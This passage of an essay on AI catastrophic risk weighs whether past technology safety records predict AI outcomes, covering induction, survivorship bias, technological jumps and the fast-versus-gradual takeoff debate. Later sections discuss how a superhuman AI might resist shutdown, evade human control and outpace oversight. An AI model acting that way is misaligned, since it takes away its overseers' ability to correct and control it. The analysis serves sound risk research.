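Boilers on land remained dangerous for decades more. In 1880, 170 of them exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In Britain, a minister told Parliament in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871, though Hansard, the parliamentary record, shows he was guessing at the number of boilers. The United States got its first national boiler code in 1915, after an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, according to ASME, the engineering society that wrote the code. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat was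 in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, so people took about a century to solve the problem.

### The ozone layer

Trial and error would have been a bad way to protect the ozone layer, because there is only one atmosphere. Chlorine and bromine from industrial chemicals destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out the chemicals.

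Countries have since eliminated nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C*, a statement from the UN's World Meteorological Organization. The organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Even this very successful repair will have taken nearly 80 years because the chemicals last so long.

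The ozone hole's size in a single year can be misleading about the long-term trend, in either direction. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, but unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, still considers the recovery on track. One of the scientists it cites estimated that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were as plentiful as in 2000.

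### Disasters that did not happen

Optimists can also point to a long list of failed warnings. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The economist Julian Simon thought that people would respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes, and in 1980 he offered Ehrlich a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals and bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would rise over ten years. All five prices fell, even though the world's population grew by some 800 million, and in 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

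Simon won partly by luck. In 2010, the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet over ten-year periods from the previous century, and Ehrlich won most of them. But Ehrlich was badly wrong about famine, his most important prediction.

A predicted harm can also fail to occur because people act on the warning. If governments had ignored the chemists, the ozone layer would not now be an example of a solved problem. Nielsen notes that this makes catastrophic risks awkward to argue about, since a convincing enough argument would lead people to prevent the catastrophe. Some past problems were therefore solved because people took warnings seriously, and those cases give no support for ignoring the next warning.

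The physicist David Deutsch has a more principled reason for optimism. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that problems are inevitable but soluble. In his view, people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit if they have the right knowledge, so every disaster that physics allows them to prevent comes from not knowing enough. He doesn't infer this from past successes, since he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in rejecting induction.

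The claim may well be true, but a soluble problem may not be solved in time. A patient can die of an infection the year before somebody discovers the antibiotic. Deutsch accepts that people may fail, and his principle is a reason to look for a solution to AI's dangers, but it does not show how long people have to find one.

### Putting a number on the record

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much confidence a run of successes justifies. Suppose each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n successes and no failures, high values look more plausible than low ones. Averaging over all of them gives the next trial a probability of success of

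(n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and takes the proportion of successes. If humanity has survived 50 major technologies, the rule gives it a 51/52 chance, or about 98%, of surviving the next one.

By the same reasoning, surviving 50 technologies gives only about an even chance (51/101) of surviving the next 50. Few people would accept a 2% risk of extinction from each big invention.

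Laplace applied the rule to the sun, which by his reckoning had risen every day for 5,000 years, but he added that anyone who understood why it rises would be far more confident than the formula implies. Knowing why something happens matters more than knowing how often it has happened, and it can also make a person less confident that it will happen again.

The formula relies on the new case being like the old ones. It is reassuring about AI only if we also assume that people will survive their failures and have time to learn from them. All three assumptions held for aircraft, boilers and the ozone layer, though people had barely enough time to learn in the case of the ozone layer.

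### A pattern that ends for a hidden reason

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. If the chicken used the rule of succession to predict whether it would be fed, it would be most confident on the morning it dies. Its evidence is accurate, but the feeding depends on the owner's plans, which the chicken can't infer from being fed.

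In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch drew the lesson from the story that people have to know why a pattern has held in order to extrapolate from it. The chicken could predict more feeding only because it had implicitly assumed some explanation, perhaps that the farmer was fond of it. If it had guessed that he was fattening it to eat, the same breakfasts would have led it to expect the opposite.

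Problems with past technologies probably got solved because people fixed them. Shapira expects this human repair to stop once AI becomes superintelligent, so he has given a specific reason for the pattern to end.

Russell's story shows only that a long run of successes cannot by itself refute someone who offers a reason why the run should stop. That person still has to show that the reason is good, because anyone can tell the same story about any trend, including the sunrise, and most trends continue the next day. A run of good behaviour by AI systems raises a similar difficulty.

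### Failures that nobody survives

Nuclear war shows that a record of survival can be weak evidence that a risk is small. At Shapira's figure of 1% a year for a civilisation-destroying nuclear war, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is 0.99^80, or about 45%. The world has had nuclear weapons for about 80 years without such a war, which would be unsurprising even if the risk were that high.

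Suppose somebody else thinks the risk is only 0.1% a year. The chance of surviving 80 years would then be about 92%, roughly twice the chance at 1% a year. A person who began undecided between the two estimates should therefore now favour the lower one by about two to one. That is weak evidence for choosing between estimates that differ tenfold. Survival is strong evidence against much higher risks, since at 5% a year the chance of surviving this long would be under 2%.

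The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. Plane crashes appear in aviation statistics, but if a war or a technology had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it. Every generation that looks back therefore finds that humanity has always avoided extinction, whether the risk was low or humanity was lucky. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this bias, but correcting for it can hardly make the record more reassuring.

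We can learn more from near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An aviation regulator would treat an incident like that as evidence of a serious fault, even though nobody died.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the worry in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People cannot put a ball back, because they have no reliable way to forget an invention. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball, and that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless societies first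 become much better at policing dangerous individuals and getting states to cooperate.

He illustrated this with an alternative history of physics. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, so only governments have built them. Nobody knew in advance that they would be this hard to make. If anyone could have made a bomb at home from ordinary materials, a few malicious people might have destroyed many cities, and physicists could not have foreseen this from any amount of experience with earlier explosives.

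Nielsen calls such discoveries "recipes for ruin", meaning instructions simple enough and cheap enough to carry out that a small group could use them to do catastrophic damage. He suspects that people will eventually find some, and that superintelligence would speed up the search. But he adds that the danger of a recipe depends on the conditions it meets, since a pathogen that would devastate one population does little harm to another that is already immune. The order of discovery matters too, because a technology that could otherwise be fatal could be manageable if its defence were discovered first.

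The evidence for a black ball is necessarily thin, and the hypothesis could be false. It still exposes a gap in the optimistic induction. After drawing many white balls, we can infer that black ones are uncommon but not that there are none, and if we keep drawing, a single black ball would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Having time to learn

Even a survivable problem can get out of hand if it grows faster than people respond. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups who disagreed about the new coronavirus. The "base-raters" expected the scare to pass because terrible pandemics are rare and there were still few cases. The "growthers" focused on the rate of increase. If cases double every three days, a hundred become about 100,000 in a month.

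The growthers were right. The United States had about a hundred confirmed cases in the first days of March and more than 180,000 by the end of the month, though wider testing accounted for part of the rise. When cases double every three days, an outbreak grows about 25-fold in the two weeks a government might take to act. The base-raters' rule was sound in general, but it didn't account for how fast cases were growing, which was the most important fact here.

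Their defenders can reply that scares often come to nothing. In 1976 the American government vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived. SARS, caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19, infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and then disappeared. Someone who extrapolated every alarming trend would have been wrong many times before being right once. All exponential growth also stops eventually, and forecasters seldom know at what point.

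People with SARS were infectious mainly when they were visibly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them, whereas people with Covid-19 often infected others before they felt ill. Someone who knew this had a reason to set the base rate aside that others could check. This standard doesn't favor either camp in the AI debate in general, but to meet it, those who expect a catastrophe need to identify an equivalent of transmission before symptoms, something measurable that would defeat the usual response.

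Superintelligence may differ from past technologies in how fast it creates problems. Nielsen thinks people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems that science has created, and says that without superintelligence he would probably leave the worry to future generations. But he worries that superintelligence could create such problems faster. A society that needed a century to make boilers safe, and will need nearly 80 years to repair the ozone layer, would be in trouble if it had to handle several comparable problems in one decade. Optimists can answer that AI would also speed up the solutions. That is plausible for software faults, which a program can find and patch, but less plausible for problems that require treaties.

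Von Neumann thought that earlier societies had partly absorbed the shocks of technology by spreading over more territory, and that this was no longer possible once the effects reached the whole earth.

### Tool, weapon or more capable species

All these calculations depend on which past cases belong in the count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of 50-year-olds, the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, and each has a different death rate. The usual advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For superintelligence the narrow classes are nearly empty, as the rule of succession makes plain:

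| What AI counts as | Past cases | Number survived | Chance of surviving the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Major technologies | 50, say | 98% |
| A weapon of mass destruction | Nuclear and biological weapons | 2 | 75% |
| A more capable species | None that humans have faced | 0 | 50% |

The last row matches Shapira's estimate only by coincidence, because the formula returns 50% for any question when it has no data. The table shows that the formula's result depends almost entirely on the choice of class.

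The case for calling AI a tool is that people build it, own it and use it for their own purposes, and that its record so far is consistent with that. It can also be compared to a weapon because it can do great harm in the wrong hands. Makrehchi makes both comparisons. He likens AI's ordinary effects to those of the Industrial Revolution and the computer, and its worst effects to those of nuclear technology. He adds that AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials.

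Neither comparison covers an AI that makes its own plans. People who fear superintelligence usually compare such an AI to humans and their effect on other animals. Humans did not hate most of the species they drove to extinction, and those species had survived every earlier danger. The AI Futures Project makes a gentler version of the point by imagining a world that has only ever contained tree shrews and is about to get Mozart. Experience with tree shrews would be a poor guide to what came next, even though intelligence may be hard to define exactly.

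The species comparison is also imperfect, because animals evolved to survive and reproduce, while developers train AI for the work they want done and control its electricity and hardware. Superintelligent AI would resemble a more capable species in its abilities, but perhaps not in its motives or independence. Premises 3 and 4 address whether those differences would protect anybody, since choosing a reference class can't settle that question.

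The choice also affects how one reads history. Makrehchi says societies absorbed upheavals such as the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Optimists who count the Columbian Exchange as a success are judging it from the newcomers' point of view. States and markets adapted, but most of the native population of the Americas died, and the survivors lost control of nearly all their land.

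Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that forecasts of AI's long-term effects depend heavily on assumptions about how history works, which technical expertise in computing cannot supply. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees accelerating growth in the history of technology, while the forecaster Theodore Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

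Experience with one class of technology can even make an expert worse at predicting another. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, was sure that the atomic bomb would never work and, as Nielsen recounts, said, "I speak as an expert in explosives." His expertise was in chemical explosives, and the atomic bomb worked on a different principle.

### What the record supports

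The record is good evidence for premise 1. People have repeatedly made dangerous technologies safer when the failures were visible, most people survived them and somebody had the power to change the design. Today's AI mostly meets these conditions, so it is reasonable to expect developers to keep reducing its everyday faults. Effective boiler inspections took a long time to get, so it is less reasonable to expect this to happen quickly or by itself.

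The record of past technologies is weak evidence, in either direction, about what happens beyond the threshold. If Shapira is right that "you can't extrapolate", that removes a reason to expect things to go well without giving a reason to expect them to go badly. Russell's chicken would have been equally unable to predict that the farmer would retire and keep it as a pet. Arguing for catastrophe requires an account of what superintelligent AI would do and why nobody could stop it.

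The record of past technologies can still help people notice when it stops applying to AI. Makrehchi suggests watching whether audits, deliberate attempts to break AI systems and incident reports reliably reduce harm, or whether harm grows faster than oversight. He also suggests watching for AI that materially improves its own training without human supervision. Boiler inspectors could have made a similar check by comparing the number of explosions with the miles travelled. For AI, such monitoring would work only if it gave people enough time to act, which depends on how suddenly the pattern breaks.

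## Discontinuity: a jump, fast growth or a change of regime

People who say that AI progress will be discontinuous mean different things. Some mean a jump, a large amount of progress made at once. Others mean fast growth, which has no jump but becomes too fast for people to respond to. A third possibility is a change of regime, in which a cause changes smoothly but its effects change abruptly, as when water cools by one more degree and freezes.

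Confusing the three leads to bad arguments. Smooth improvement in AI's abilities is evidence against a jump, but it is compatible with both fast growth and a change of regime.

### A jump in capability

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years early it arrives. Suppose a machine scores 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. At that rate, it would score 610 after five more years. If a new design scores 800 by then, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the design has arrived 95 years early.

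Whether a development counts as a discontinuity depends on the curve that people extrapolate. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential trend in the size of the largest British warships, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the warships' growth rate had been rising, and a hyperbola fits their sizes better than an exponential. On that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Someone who already expects AI progress to accelerate will likewise see fewer jumps in it than someone who expects a steady rate.

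### Growth too fast to react to

Suppose an AI system's ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Months since the start | Ability (start = 1) | Months to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 18 | 4 | 3 |
| 21 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 0.75 |

The doublings take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which adds up to 24, so any number of them fits within two years. Ability after t months is 24/(24 − t), a smooth curve that passes through every row of the table. At each moment, ability is only slightly higher than the moment before.

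A government that needs six months to pass a law would manage well at first. Ability would rise by a third while it passed a law begun at the start, but sevenfold while it passed one begun at month 17. A competitor who stayed six months behind the leader would also face a widening gap in ability. The leader would be 1.5 times as capable as the competitor at month 12 and seven times as capable at month 23.

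The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process like this in 1985, in which AI researchers that run on computers double the speed of those computers, and so make the next doubling in half the time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research organisation Forethought, shows why the real process could not reach infinity. Each round of improvement takes some time, because the next system has to be designed, trained or built. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Growth could still be very fast. If ability doubled in each round, and rounds shortened to a minimum of one month, ability would eventually grow about 4,000-fold a year.

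The *AI 2027* forecasters expect this kind of discontinuity, though they would not call it that. The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's role in AI research will increase gradually, and says "there are no discontinuities in our model". It compares this to Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though its slope is also continuous, with each point only a little higher than the point a millimetre away.

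### A change of regime

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If it is 0.99, a reaction that starts with a million splits has about 43 in its thousandth generation. If it is 1.01, the reaction has about 21 billion by then. A 2% increase in the factor turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

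Enrico Fermi's team crossed this line on 2 December 1942, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. They pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time, and after each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase, before he shut the pile down.

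The multiplication factor during that run was 1.0006. Yudkowsky used the story in a 2008 essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, to show that a regular, repeating process can still produce a sharp break. Someone who had watched the radiation repeatedly level off that morning, without knowing why, would have expected it to level off again. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, adds that a further rise of about 0.65% in the factor would have made the reaction too fast to control.

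Fermi was safe because his theory let him calculate in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody understands AI nearly that well, so nobody can calculate how close it is to a similar threshold.

The comparison is loose, as Yudkowsky admits. Neutrons repeat the same step, whereas an AI that improved itself would have to find a new improvement each time, and these might get harder to find. AI may also have no such line. But a change of regime does not require AI to improve itself. If an AI system resists being switched off, the people trying to do it will succeed and repair it if it is slightly weaker than they are, but fail if it is slightly stronger. A small difference in ability could therefore make a very large difference to what happens next.

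### How often technologies jump

Researchers at AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of other technologies to estimate how likely a jump is in AI. For their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), they collected inventions that might have been sudden advances, chose measures on which each might stand out, and gathered historical data. They then compared each new data point with the earlier trend. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

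They examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Many of these apparent jumps came from trends that were too noisy or poorly recorded to extrapolate with confidence. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
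- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the first nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these jumps. This overstates how common they are, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to have jumps. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 2% over twenty years. But most of the jumps happened after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better, so the modern rate may be higher. In the trends that had at least one such jump, the jumps accounted on average for 38% of all the progress.

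Several of the jumps had a gradual cause. Katja Grace (2020) gives flight as an example in *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update on the project. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When two pilots managed this in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped suddenly, but someone tracking the range of aircraft could have seen it coming. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the jump caused by ballistic missiles in the same way.

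Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other trends. The researchers found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for these features, counting the less robust ones, and 0.7 for the other trends. A rich enthusiast can build an enormous ship that nobody needs. The owners of the *Great Eastern*, for example, failed to fill it. A sudden advance is harder to make in something that many people are already trying to improve. This suggests that a jump in one of AI's skills is more likely than a jump in its general usefulness.

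The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jumps of more than ten years. This is slightly reassuring, but the measure is a poor guide to importance. AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the image-recognition trend, which was itself only two years old.

Grace also noticed that progress tended to be faster after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds for AI, people who see a jump should expect faster progress to follow.

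### The case of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a technological jump. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from about half that of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

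Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warned against attributing the jump to the chain reaction, and so against expecting a similar jump from AI if it can set off a chain reaction of improvements. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions. Nuclear weapons were so much stronger because splitting atoms releases vastly more energy than rearranging them into different molecules, and engineers had no intermediate source of energy to use first. She saw no obvious equivalent in AI. The change of regime in the Chicago pile and the jump in the bomb's power had largely separate causes.

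The jump also disappears when the measure is explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimated that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. Including the cost of the research and factories raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. These estimates are rough, and the one for TNT leaves out the rest of the bomb, but they don't suggest that the first nuclear weapons provided more explosive power for the money.

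Even without a jump in value for money on the first day, nuclear weapons gave governments only a few years to adjust. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that by 1950, with the development cost spread over more than 100 bombs, nuclear weapons cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

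Google DeepMind bases its safety plans partly on an assumption that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call "approximate continuity". They assume that AI's general abilities will improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers increase the computing power, data and research effort that go into it. They don't assume that abilities will improve smoothly over time, and they explicitly allow for fast growth. If AI takes over much of the research, effort could multiply within months, and ability could rise sharply in that time without violating the assumption.

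The assumption matters because, if it holds, engineers can test their safety methods on each generation of AI, find the mistakes and prepare for the next generation or two. If a single step could lead from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would have to prepare for everything at once. Shah and colleagues can tolerate occasional surprises, provided that these are small enough and confined to particular skills.

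They begin with base rates, relying partly on AI Impacts' study. They also argue that jumps should be rare in a field with thousands of researchers and billions of dollars, because the work divides into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternative routes to the same goal, progress is the sum of many separate advances, so one advance makes less difference to the total.

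Their second body of evidence comes from AI itself. Researchers have often predicted a large model's average score over many tasks from the scores of smaller models. Gadre and colleagues, whose 2024 study they cite, predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power used to train the model. Predictions over longer ranges are less accurate. Owen found errors of up to 20 percentage points on broad benchmarks when extrapolating to ten times the computing power.

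Scores on individual tasks are less predictable. Models sometimes make little progress on a task as they grow and then improve abruptly, which researchers call emergence. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy went from guessing to more than 90% from one model to the next. Their two examples are a set of arithmetic word problems and a puzzle about judging decisions by their results. In both, developers had increased the computing power about tenfold or more between models, so smaller increases might have shown a smoother rise.

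The way researchers score a task can also make steady improvement in skill look like a jump. If a problem has ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve the whole problem about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). At 95% per step it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time.

Shah and colleagues are more careful than researchers who conclude that most emergence is an illusion. People usually care whether the whole problem gets solved, and they may identify the smoother measure only after the abrupt change has surprised them. This seriously limits how much reassurance about AI anyone can take from smooth trends. A long plan to evade human control would also have many steps, so a modest improvement in reliability at each step could take it from almost always failing to usually working.

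The argument for future jumps that Shah and colleagues find most plausible involves such a threshold. An AI may need to reason coherently to a certain degree before many abilities become available together. Chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, is a partial precedent because it helps only models above a certain size. But average performance with the technique still improves smoothly as models grow, and other technologies have thresholds without often jumping, so Shah and colleagues expect the effect to be small. They are more worried that outsiders might discover a new method that takes few resources and gets more out of a model already in wide use, which would give many people untested abilities at the same time.

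The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. It finds that sudden, broad improvements in AI methods have been rare, but that there is too little evidence to rule them out. It adds that a conceptual breakthrough might take years to have much effect, because engineers have to make it work on existing hardware and at large scale.

### The record since 2025

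The trend data in DeepMind's case end in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose fast, but the rise took nearly two years and many models, so it does not show a jump. It does not confirm DeepMind's assumption either, because testing that would require knowing how much computing power and research effort went into each model, and companies keep much of this secret.

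The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also hard to interpret, because any single problem goes from unsolved to solved in one step, however gradually the solver has improved. The evidence for a jump would be better if AI had begun solving a whole class of problems far beyond those it could solve a few months earlier, with little increase in resources.

Narayanan's team found that agents' reliability has improved slowly. This makes a sudden, general jump look less likely, since unreliable agents fail at long tasks. But the ten-step problem suggests that gradual improvement in reliability could itself bring an abrupt change.

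### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

AI researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it "takeoff". Yudkowsky has long expected it to be sudden. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, made the best-known case that it will be gradual. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 essay that collects their arguments, finds that they disagree mainly about what happens before AI matches humans at everything. Both expect progress to be extremely fast by then.

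Christiano's main argument is that somebody will build a very powerful AI before anybody builds an incredibly powerful one. If developers can make something work well in a year, they can usually make a slightly worse version a little sooner, and they can make money by doing so. He expected AI to produce something like 50% annual economic growth before it produced 100%, probably with years between the two. People would then see the world changing dramatically before AI could overpower them.

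Yudkowsky thinks AI may behave like a nuclear pile. Below some level, an AI that tries to improve AI would produce a few advances and run out of ideas, but above it, each advance would lead to enough others to keep the process going. He thinks a long, gentle transition is unlikely because it would require the returns on these advances to be finely balanced.

Yudkowsky's evidence that intelligence can have such a level comes partly from chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA by his figure, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. But humans have built cities and travelled to the moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. He suggests that one improvement led to another. Perhaps a better understanding of other minds helped early humans develop language, which led to politics, which then rewarded cleverness even more. Evolution could have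 worked at a steady pace and still produced what looks like a sudden break. If minds are like this, a modest improvement in AI might also have enormous consequences.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, which mostly didn't depend on skill with technology. A few simple changes that hadn't been selected for could therefore have made them much better at technology. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately work on useful abilities, so they are likely to find the easy improvements early and produce a series of increasingly useful systems with no great gap between them.

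AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the same objection and adds another. Humans may owe much of their success to language and sharing inventions, which make groups more capable, and less to better individual brains. A human who grew up alone in a forest would not invent much.

These replies seriously weaken the comparison as evidence that AI's useful abilities will jump, but they apply less well to abilities that developers are not trying to produce. No company trains its AI to escape human control, just as evolution did not select apes for building rockets. If the ability to escape comes as a by-product of training AI to do research and carry out long projects, it could appear more suddenly than the abilities that companies measure and sell.

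Another reply in defence of a sudden takeoff is that weak early AI systems may exist without mattering much. Early cars were slow and unreliable, and people kept using horses until cars became good enough to replace them. Christiano could be right that there will be a series of intermediate AI systems, and the world might still change little until one of the last ones arrives.

The two sides also imagine different machines. Rob Bensinger, then of MIRI, offered what he called an unfair caricature, in which two people who know no nuclear physics argue about how powerful an atomic bomb might be. One pictures an improved form of TNT and the other a small sun. Each bases their forecast on their picture, and they can't use data about TNT to find out which picture is right. For AI, the equivalent question is whether general intelligence consists of many separate skills that each help a little, or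 of a few that do little until they are combined. Today's AI is some evidence for the first view, because it is already very useful though it lacks some human abilities.

### Which discontinuity the argument needs

Shapira expects a sudden break, but the argument for catastrophe does not depend on a jump. Premises 2 and 3, that AI will cross the threshold and that people cannot correct it afterwards, together describe a change of regime. A large enough jump, fast growth, or slow growth that continued for long enough would each carry AI across the threshold.

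*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, describes this as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap shifts in AI's favour whenever AI's abilities grow faster than people's means of control. Suppose that, on some common scale, control starts 12 points ahead and rises by 8 points a year while AI rises by 10. Control then loses its lead after six years, even though both grow at a steady rate. But the paper also notes that a worsening gap doesn't by itself show that control will fail. If AI grows faster for only the first two years in this example, control keeps an 8-point lead.

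Evidence of smooth progress therefore does not refute Shapira's argument. Even if DeepMind's researchers are right about continuity, AI could still reach a level at which nobody can switch it off.

AI Impacts argues against sudden changes in AI's effects as well as its abilities. If crossing some line makes a product a hundred times more valuable, companies will spend heavily to cross it, and the first products beyond it will be so expensive that buyers gain little at first. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. But the argument applies only to things people want and pay for. Nobody is trying to buy an AI that can overrule them, so no price would rise to offset the change. AI Impacts also points out that humans differ greatly in skill and that AI will overtake them at different tasks at different times. This is a better reason to expect the threshold to be a wide band. People might then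 lose control of some things well before others.

Smooth progress still matters a good deal for safety. If AI improves in small steps, developers can use a trusted system to supervise a slightly more capable one, then use that one to supervise the next. This could work even if the steps came quickly, but probably not across a large jump, because the supervisor would be much less capable than the system it supervised. Small steps also make a warning more likely, but do not guarantee one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that a milder ability must appear, and testers must detect it, before the dangerous one arrives.

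Shapira's "You can't extrapolate" is therefore too sweeping. Fermi extrapolated successfully to the 57th layer, and anyone tracking aircraft range could have predicted the fall in Atlantic crossing times. Both predictions required knowing the threshold and which quantity was approaching it. With AI, people can extrapolate test scores and computing power reasonably well, but nobody knows at what score people could no longer correct a system. The most relevant trend would be how often people manage to stop and repair AI systems that are working against them, and how that changes as the systems improve.

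## Why AI that outdoes humans would escape correction

People have usually stopped dangerous machines before repairing them. An inspector who distrusted a steam boiler could order its fire put out, and the boiler did nothing to prevent it. According to premises 2 and 3 of Shapira's argument, an AI that outdoes humans would act to keep itself running.

The threshold in those premises combines a claim about skill (AI will steer events better than people can) with a claim about power (people will then be unable to overrule it). Premise 3 is therefore true by definition, and premise 2 has to support both claims. Because the evidence for the two claims is very different, the argument is clearer if premise 2 is the claim about skill and premise 3 is the claim about power.

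### Why present AI stops and waits

Shapira thinks people can know how a contest with an AI that steers better than they do would end, even if they know nothing about its design. He says that as a teenager he would have guessed that the prime numbers never run out, but would have denied that anyone could know it, until he learned of Euclid's proof. He believes there are similarly general facts about intelligent systems, and he calls the study of them "intelladynamics".

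Chess illustrates his point. A beginner who plays the best chess program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict the result, knowing only that the program aims at checkmate and is better at getting there. But this prediction depends on both sides starting with the same pieces. A grandmaster who started a queen ahead would have a good chance in a slow game against any program. Humans would start far ahead of AI in the real world, since they control the power stations, factories and armies. An AI that was better at steering toward its goals would win only if it was good enough to overcome that lead, and nobody has proved how good that is.

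In June 2026, Shapira described AI as a country of geniuses with "a very convenient level of capabilities", because they still eventually stop making progress and wait for the next instruction. He expects a breakthrough as important as GPT-4 or Claude Code to remove this limit. He doesn't claim to know when, and says he couldn't have predicted in 2015 that GPT-4 would come in 2023.

So far the limit has receded in much smaller steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own by the time they take a skilled person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the length has recently doubled about every four months. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and METR had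 few tasks long enough to test it further. At that pace, task length would double seven more times in a little over two years, reaching about 2,000 hours, or a person's working year.

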